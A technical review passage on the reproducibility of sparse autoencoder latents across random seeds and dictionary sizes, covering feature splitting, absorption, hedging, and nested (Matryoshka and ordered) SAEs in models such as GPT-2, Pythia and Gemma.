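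Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the stable and unstable latents mattered. They switched off a random set from each group, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from the remaining latents, and measured the reconstruction error and the damage to the model's next-token predictions. To compensate for the rarity of unstable latents, they switched off four times as many of them. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm on both measures. Stable latents therefore carry most of what the SAE captures about the model's predictions. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent with little average effect could still matter in the few passages where it fires.

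As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE made a bigger difference than the amount of training data, as these results for the same layer of GPT-2 show. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
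|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK (one limit for a whole batch of tokens) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of $k$) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
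| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the L1-trained SAE had almost no unstable latents, but it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between stability and reconstruction, though their results suggest it isn't a strict one. The L1-trained SAE needed 91 active latents to reconstruct the activations about as well as the TopK SAE did with 32, but it had far fewer unstable latents. JumpReLU matched the reconstruction of the best TopK SAE and had a third as many unstable latents.

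Other models gave less regular results. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to 65,536. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47% over the same range. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less therefore does not always hold.

To test whether SAEs would produce recurring latents from any input, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable latents largely disappeared, so recurrence depends on something GPT-2 acquired in training. Many latents still received good automatic descriptions, so a readable latent need not reflect anything the model learned.

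### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent may fail to recur because the original SAE fitted noise, or because the retrained SAE represents the same subspace with different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. In samples of equal size, the unstable latents effectively filled about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. The unstable latents also lay in much the same dimensions across seeds. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one run accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs, and a simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

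This result is weaker than it may sound. The unstable latents' subspace is smaller than the stable latents', but it still has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random 500-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activation space would capture about 65% of the squared length of an average direction. The overlap between runs is therefore convincing only to the extent that it also holds for far fewer leading dimensions. Even if the whole subspace is a robust part of the network, it has far too many dimensions to explain any particular behavior.

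To show that the process could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 of the features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, but the subspace those latents spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

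Rotation within the plane probably can't explain the low match rate alone. If all the latents lay in the plane, a latent from one run would rarely be more than 46 degrees from all 20 latents in another, so most should have matched at the 0.7 threshold. The low rate suggests that many learned latents also pointed partly out of the plane.

In this experiment the 20 features in the plane were real, because the researchers had put them there, but the SAEs failed to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues later recovered some of them by examining the SAE's errors on activations where exactly one unstable latent was active. An unstable latent can therefore be a sign of real features that the SAE has mixed up, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

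### Crowded latents

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with close neighbors are more stable across seeds than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, as one might if unstable latents come from regions where an SAE is free to choose among many directions. They thought that every run would be forced to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation.

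Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the middle of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out latents with a match in only one. They measured crowding by the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. With 64 active latents, crowding alone ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Firing frequency, which earlier work had linked to consistency, did so 61% of the time. Combining crowding and firing frequency with four other measurements raised the figure to 87%.

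Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the second SAE's dictionary, which kept its internal geometry but destroyed any real correspondence with the first. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance. This rules out one version of a trivial explanation for the result, that a crowded latent matches something in another SAE simply because both dictionaries have many latents in that region.

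Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. For stable latents, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest for the most crowded latents, at 0.95, and was 0.87 for the most isolated. This is much better evidence than the similarity of two directions, because it shows that the matched latents detect the same thing. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that the latents have the same effect on the network.

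Lim and colleagues present the firing data as evidence against the idea that a crowded latent recurs only because every run puts some direction near it, which is one way the subspace account could explain their result. They are right to reject this explanation, and geometry gives another reason to do so. Even if all 8,192 directions lay in one subspace, random directions would often come within 46 degrees of each other only if that subspace had about 20 dimensions or fewer. The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found have more than 20 times as many dimensions.

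But Lim and colleagues compared firing patterns only for stable latents, so their result does little to challenge the subspace account of unstable ones. The two findings are compatible because a subspace of this size need not be crowded. Several hundred directions can share 450 dimensions with no two of them close together. Stable latents could form tight groups of related concepts that every SAE finds, while unstable latents are spread thinly over a region that each SAE divides up differently.

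The artificial example fits less well. Its unstable features were the twenty that shared a plane, which is extremely crowded. Lim and colleagues' result suggests that few crowded regions in Pythia-70M are like this. A direct test would measure crowding for the unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs, and check whether groups of unstable latents from different runs fire on the same tokens even though no single pair does.

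Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every training run represents with many latents, and that isolated latents are more often accidents of the starting weights. If so, crowding could save researchers the expense of extra training runs, because they can measure it from a single run. A predictor that Lim and colleagues fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on two larger Pythia models. It worked on GPT-2 too, though less well, after an adjustment for differences in scale.

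### Making runs agree

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report consistency across runs as routinely as they report reconstruction and sparsity. If each run gives different latents, researchers have to label them all again, and nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent. In an earlier version of the paper, they also wrote that many applications, such as removing a piece of knowledge by switching off its latents, already assume consistency.

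Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. They measured consistency by the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, and found about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because the average can be 0.80 even if fewer than 80% of latents recur. For example, it would be 0.80 if 60% of the latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

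On artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions much better than L1-trained SAEs (scores of 0.97 and 0.63, respectively), but in real models, L1-trained SAEs are more consistent. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues set $k$ to the true number of active features in their artificial data, and nobody knows that number for a real model.

Undertraining is a simpler cause of disagreement. In Liu's experiments on a small network trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction error stopped falling by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that decoder similarity can be within 1.5% of the chance level even when reconstruction seems to have converged. Low reconstruction error therefore does not show that an SAE's latents have stopped changing.

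The amount of training data also affects how many latents match between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Some weaker matches were misleading. In one pair, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

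Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentages suggest, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features.

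Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the ordinary encoder, which computes the latents' values in one quick step and often misses the best values for the dictionary. They solved for the best sparse values separately for each activation before every update to the dictionary. They also penalized latents that fired together and pointed in similar directions. Across two vision models and two language models, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, about 18% above the average of six other designs but only 2% above the best of them. The values of matched latents agreed 13% more strongly than in the best of the other designs.

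In Choi and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, the SAEs that agreed most across seeds had usually also recovered the true directions (correlation 0.90). The researchers note, however, that agreement alone does not establish recovery. They built the artificial activations as sparse sums of directions, which is the structure every SAE assumes, and real activations may not have that structure.

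Runs can also easily agree for the wrong reasons. Some researchers reset latents that have stopped firing during training. When Liu tried this, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.89 early in training but later fell below the level seen without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned about the network.

### What recurrence can and cannot show

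Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues kept even the order of the data the same between runs. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their runs easier to match. If so, reordering the data would reduce the measured agreement.

If a latent rarely recurs across seeds, the network's activations did not by themselves determine it, because the network was the same in every run. This is evidence against treating the latent as a unit of the network's mechanism, even if it is easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the mechanism uses the information the latent carries, since that information may lie in a subspace that every run recovers.

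Latents may also be unstable because the network has more features than the dictionary has room for, so each run learns a different selection of the rare ones. The citation latent that Paulo and Belrose found could be a real feature that the other run left out. If lack of room were the main problem, runs with larger dictionaries should agree more. Agreement rose with dictionary size in GPT-2's layer 4, but it fell in layer 7 of Pythia-160M and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Lack of room may therefore explain some failures, but it can't be the general explanation.

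Gerasimov and colleagues tried to build a better dictionary by pooling latents from many runs, removing duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But during that training, some latents drifted toward directions that recur less often. Since the training optimizes only for reconstruction, these less reproducible directions seem to be useful for it.

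A high reappearance rate shows that a latent isn't an accident of the starting weights, and the experiment with random weights shows that it depends on what the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also recommend stability as a practical filter for faithfulness, meaning that a latent reflects the network's real workings. Instability is a good reason to discard a latent, but stability is much weaker evidence that a latent is faithful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time on the same data, but this doesn't show that those directions are parts of the mechanism.

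SAEs could be consistently wrong in a similar way. If the sparsity requirement favors merging two features that often occur together, such as "blue" and "square", every seed may produce the same "blue square" latent. This agreement across seeds would be pseudo-robustness. The latent would even pass the random-weights control, because it would still depend on features that only a trained network has. Researchers have to change the method or the dictionary size to detect this error.

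Similar caution applies when runs share a seed. Gemma Scope is a large public collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues had used the collection to match latents in adjacent layers, with good results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

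A shared seed could cause some of the agreement between layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so activations in adjacent layers are similar. If latent 500 starts with the same direction in both layers' SAEs and then trains on similar activations, it may well end up with a similar direction in both, even if another seed would have led to a different one. Some of the agreement is probably real, since Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 that stable latents, which by definition do not depend on a particular seed, were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. But separating the two causes in Gemma Scope would require training more SAEs.

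The numbering of the latents can reveal that two SAEs started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents from SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. In two of the pairs, both latents have the same number (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). If the starting weights were independent, any given pair would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of sharing a number. The two SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights, so SAEs with different seeds would probably have agreed even less.

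## Changing the size of the dictionary

The effect of dictionary size is harder to judge than that of the random seed, because researchers choose the size deliberately and a larger dictionary should contain something a smaller one lacks. The extra latents could add detail to the smaller dictionary's latents, cover things it left out, or divide the same activations differently.

### Feature splitting

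In 2023, Bricken and colleagues saw the first signs of what they called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters in base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The third fired on strings that encoded ordinary text, though it seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded them. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

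"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". In a smaller dictionary, one latent would stand for a cluster of similar true features, so the dictionary would summarize the full set. The paper also observed that the relationship between dictionaries of different sizes was more complicated than a tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one size to the next.

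In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes, with no similar latents nearby in the smallest. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Common concepts were much more likely to have a latent than rare ones. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

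### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) systematically studied the effect of dictionary size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called stitching.

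Stitching works because an SAE's reconstruction is the sum of the separate contributions of its latents. If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, each twice the size of the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

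Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by direction. A latent is novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, roughly the similarity above which adding a latent to the smaller SAE stopped helping. "Novel" is therefore a rough label whose meaning depends on the model.

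Since adding a reconstruction latent duplicates information, Leask and colleagues swapped these latents instead. They linked latents across the two SAEs when their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. They turned the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups, and repeated the process up to 12,288 latents.

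In the smallest pair, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents (43%) were novel, and adding them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher where this latent fired than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE therefore seems to have missed this phrase rather than represented it coarsely.

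The whole step from 768 to 1,536 latents lowers the error by 18%, so novel latents account for about half of the improvement and the swaps for the rest. Leask and colleagues report in their main text that swapping lowers the error on average, but they write in an appendix caption that it generally raises the error while reducing the number of active latents. For this pair, the totals imply that the swaps together lower the error, though perhaps a few of them account for most of the reduction.

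Some latents may look novel only because the SAEs started from different random weights. This probably explains only a small part of the 43%, because when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Those SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, which tends to make SAEs with different seeds learn similar latents. In TopK SAEs, more than half of the latents can differ between seeds, so the same method would label many latents as novel that differ only because of the starting weights.

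### Blue squares

Some reconstruction latents each closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Splitting can't explain these, because a latent that splits off from a broader one should have only one parent. Leask and colleagues explain them with an example about colors and shapes.

Suppose a network stores three colors and three shapes along six perpendicular directions, and every input shows one colored shape. An SAE with six latents can match the six directions. A blue square then activates two latents, "blue" and "square", each with a value of 1, so the sparsity term is 2. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one latent for each combination, with a direction midway between those of the color and the shape. A blue square then activates a single latent with a value of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the sparsity term is also 1.41.

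Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the sparsity term is 29% lower with nine latents. A TopK SAE that allows one active latent per input favors combining color and shape even more strongly, because a "blue" latent alone can't reconstruct a blue square. The sparsity requirement therefore favors a "blue square" latent even though this network stores color and shape separately.

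Retraining would probably give the same nine latents, but a smaller dictionary can reveal that they are compounds. With only six latents, the nine combinations can't each have their own.

To find out whether real latents are compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE rather than a network's activations. It was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions in one of their GPT-2 SAEs from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using an average of four per direction.

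The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. Its answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

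The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a similar number of latents (3,072) trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions were only slightly worse. The latents of a large dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from the latents of smaller ones.

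The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" latent may have a large component of its own beyond science, fame and Germany. The meta-latents needn't be atomic either, since a meta-SAE is trained for sparsity like any other SAE and could also form compounds.

### An unlimited dictionary

The same preference undermines the conjecture that an SAE with unlimited latents would find the true features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, considers what happens when the dictionary has room for as many latents as could be useful. If $d_i$ are decoder directions of length 1 and $z_i$ are the latents' values, which are never negative, then

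$$\Big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\rVert \le \sum_i z_i .$$

The length of an SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the constant bias, is at most its sparsity penalty, and the two are equal only if all the active latents point the same way. So if several latents with different directions reconstruct an activation, one latent pointing straight at it could do so with a smaller penalty. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one latent for each direction in which the training data lie, measured from the bias, so that it catalogs the training activations rather than the features behind them.

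Dorrell shows that adding latents to the dictionary stops lowering the loss once every activation's reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$, which is half the coefficient on the L1 penalty in this version of the loss. The analysis ignores the limitations of an SAE's simple encoder, so a real SAE may not reach this optimum.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment in which the number of features leveled off as the dictionary grew, but only when the L1 coefficient was 0.1 or more. With a coefficient of 0.01, the number kept rising, and a coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely. The SAEs were trained on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, whose task was simple enough to limit the number of possible meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half the width of the layer to 16 times its width.

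The paper interprets a plateau as a sign that the SAE is measuring the network's own structure. Dorrell's result suggests that the plateau may instead depend on the penalty. A heavier penalty lets the SAE tolerate larger errors, so the dictionary should stop growing sooner whatever the network contains. A plateau would be better evidence of the network's structure if it stayed at the same level over a wide range of penalties.

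### Feature absorption

Splitting is often harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) examined how SAEs represent the first letter of a word in the model Gemma-2-2B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to find a direction for each letter. In one SAE, two latents matched the probe for L. One fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on those starting with an uppercase "L". Both descriptions are accurate, and together the two latents cover the general property of starting with L.

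The letter S gave a more troubling result. In another SAE, latent 6510 fired on words starting with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

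Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off latent 1085 harmed the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S component from latent 1085's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore did use the S direction to spell "short", but the SAE had moved that direction into the latent for the word. Chanin and colleagues call it feature absorption when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its role.

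The cause is again the sparsity requirement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1, and $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Let the "short" latent's direction include a share $\delta$ of $f_1$, from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On the word "short", the two latents can reconstruct the activation perfectly for any $\delta$. If decoder directions must have length 1, the sparsity cost is

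$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

The first term is the value of the "starts with S" latent and the second is the value of the "short" latent. Their total falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, the same decrease as for the blue square. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the absorbing direction can grow longer, so the total falls from 2 to 1. Better training doesn't prevent absorption, because absorption lowers the loss.

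The latent for a general feature can fire more weakly when a specific feature is present, even if the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. In one simulation, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still fired at only two-thirds of its normal strength when both were present.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a later benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, in which increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE. The usual measure counts only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The measure also covers only first letters, and in Gemma-2-2B it works only up to layer 17, because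 by then the model has copied the letter to another position in the text. Much less is known about absorption of more abstract properties.

Absorption makes a label such as "starts with S" misleading. Latent 6510 may fire almost only on words that start with S, but a word can start with S without making it fire. Example passages won't reveal these exceptions, because they show only where the latent fires. Similarly, a latent used to detect deception would miss some kinds of deception if more specific latents had absorbed them.

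Absorption also weakens the evidence from matching latents. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, the general latent kept the correct decoder direction, and only its encoder changed. Two SAEs could therefore have "starts with S" latents with identical decoder directions that miss different words that start with S. Stitching and most comparisons between seeds would count these latents as a perfect match. A match is good evidence that the direction is robust, but not that the latents fire on the same inputs.

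### Why an SAE can't keep both dog and Labrador

Dorrell shows that this exclusion is a general property of optimal dictionaries. Consider two latents, "dog" and "Labrador", whose decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$. Let $\bar z$ be the value of "Labrador" minus its average. A necessary condition for an optimal dictionary is that $-\cos\theta$ lie within the range of

$$\frac{\bar z}{\lvert \min \bar z\rvert}$$

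on inputs where "dog" is off. Since every Labrador is a dog, "Labrador" is then always at its minimum, and the fraction is always −1. The condition holds only if $\cos\theta=1$, which means that the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain distinct latents for both a category and one of its subtypes, whatever the network does.

The autoencoder can avoid the conflict by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by keeping a latent that looks like "dog" but represents only dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. The second is absorption, which Dorrell describes as splitting with a leftover category.

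Dorrell checked the condition on a GPT-2 SAE trained on English web text. On that kind of text, there were no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 frequently active latents. There were violations when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords fired so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was on. Because the absence of nesting holds only on text like the SAE's training data, it is weak evidence about how GPT-2 organizes categories.

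### Too few latents

Small dictionaries avoid some absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. They gave an SAE with a single latent two perpendicular features. The second feature occurred only when the first did, and in 20% of those cases. The latent tilted toward the second feature when it should have matched the first exactly. Its cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the first. The tilted latent reconstructs the first feature slightly less well, but makes up for this by capturing some of the second.

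One way to measure hedging in language models is to add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue the training, and measure how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging measured this way was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still present at 65,536.

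Small dictionaries are therefore not the clean summaries of larger ones that Bricken and colleagues had hoped for. Their latents may contain pieces of features that happen to occur together, while larger dictionaries have more absorption. There may be no size at which an SAE avoids both problems.

### Nested dictionaries

One response is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a single dictionary whose first latents must also work as a smaller dictionary. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Leaving out a term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is

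$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert h-\hat h_m\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the later latent's help. The "starts with S" latent then has a reason to keep firing on that word.

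With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still fired on those names.

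Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has weakened. They scored well on two tests of whether a researcher can remove one concept without disturbing others. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin recommended against both tests in a 2026 audit. Scores on both could get worse as an SAE trained. On one test, a dictionary built from true features, with exactly correct values, scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, and Matryoshka SAEs also did better on another test that passed the audit.

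The smallest dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they tend to hedge. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Giving the nested losses different weights improves the balance but eliminates neither fault. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. The researcher must also choose several dictionary sizes instead of one, and a category can have a general latent only if that latent is in one of the smaller dictionaries.

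Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, use as many nested dictionaries as possible, with one ending at each latent. Their ordered SAE should learn features in order from most to least frequent. They present a theorem that minimizing the SAE's loss recovers the true features in this order, provided that the sparse representation of the data is unique.

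The theorem seems to need a further assumption. Suppose all the directions are correct, and the first feature sometimes occurs with later ones. Tilting the first direction slightly toward those later features, which is a form of hedging, lowers the one-latent dictionary's error in proportion to the tilt, while the full dictionary's error rises only with the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total loss, so the true directions don't minimize it.

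On artificial data with 100 features, the ordered SAE's directions still had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with about 0.5 for standard and Matryoshka SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs learned their latents in a more consistent order across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs did. The latents themselves agreed less across seeds overall, although the first one or two thousand of the 4,096 agreed more.

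### A change of resolution or a choice of units

One interpretation of these findings is that splitting is a change of resolution. Biologists recognize both the genus *Canis* and the species within it, and the finer classification doesn't make the coarser one false. Similarly, a network could have a feature for base64 and also features for digits and letters in base64. A small dictionary would show the first, and a large one would show the others. Another interpretation is that the features depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and nothing in the network corresponds to the boundaries between them.

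Novel latents fit the first interpretation well. If larger dictionaries only divided the same information more finely, the "make sure" latent would not have reduced the smaller SAE's error. Larger dictionaries also tend to cover rarer concepts, much as a more sensitive instrument picks up fainter signals. Novel latents are evidence against any available dictionary being complete, but the features in an incomplete dictionary can still be real.

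The comparison to biological classification fits compound latents less well. Each species belongs to one genus, but "blue square" belongs equally to "blue" and "square". A large dictionary made of such latents therefore cuts across the small dictionary's categories instead of subdividing them, and it would do so even if the network never used the combinations. Absorption is even harder to describe as a change of resolution, because no useful classification has a category for words that start with S except "short", with a list of exceptions that grows as categories are added.

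If an ordinary SAE can't keep distinct latents for a category and its subcategory, such as "dog" and "Labrador", then the disappearance of "dog" from a large dictionary is no evidence that the network lacks it. Researchers therefore can't decide whether both levels are real by looking for both in one ordinary dictionary. Dorrell argues similarly that the splitting of base64 features probably doesn't show that networks fail to represent hierarchies.

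The later layers would provide more direct evidence. If a split reflects a distinction that the network uses, the separate cases should have different effects on later computation, and some do seem to. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to come next. In a larger dictionary, one of the narrower latents made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while another, for abstract algebra, did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

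But different effects don't show that the network treats a combination as a unit, because a compound latent would have them too. A "blue square" latent raises the probability of words related to blue and words related to squares because its direction contains both. A latent for "the" in machine learning could likewise combine the effect of "the" with the effect of the topic. Researchers would need to find an effect that differs from the sum of its parts' effects. Bricken and colleagues studied the final layer of a one-layer model, where the effects of directions on the output scores essentially add up, so this test could hardly succeed there. In a deeper model, later layers could respond to the combination itself.

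In other cases the network does not seem to use the divisions. Latent 1085 affected the spelling of "short" only through the S direction it shares with latent 6510. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from work by Braun and colleagues, in which an SAE used 593 latents for one direction with very high variance. Changing the activations along that direction had no effect on the network's output except at the first position in the text. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output used only two latents for it. The number of latents in a region can therefore reflect how much the activations vary there, whether or not that variation affects the network's output.

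Splitting can also hide a feature that the network uses. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests latents by calculating how strongly their decoder directions engage a model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. Fewer latents passed in the larger dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper suggests that splitting is one reason. If attention responds to one general direction and several narrower latents each carry only a fraction of it, each latent scores lower, and a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters.

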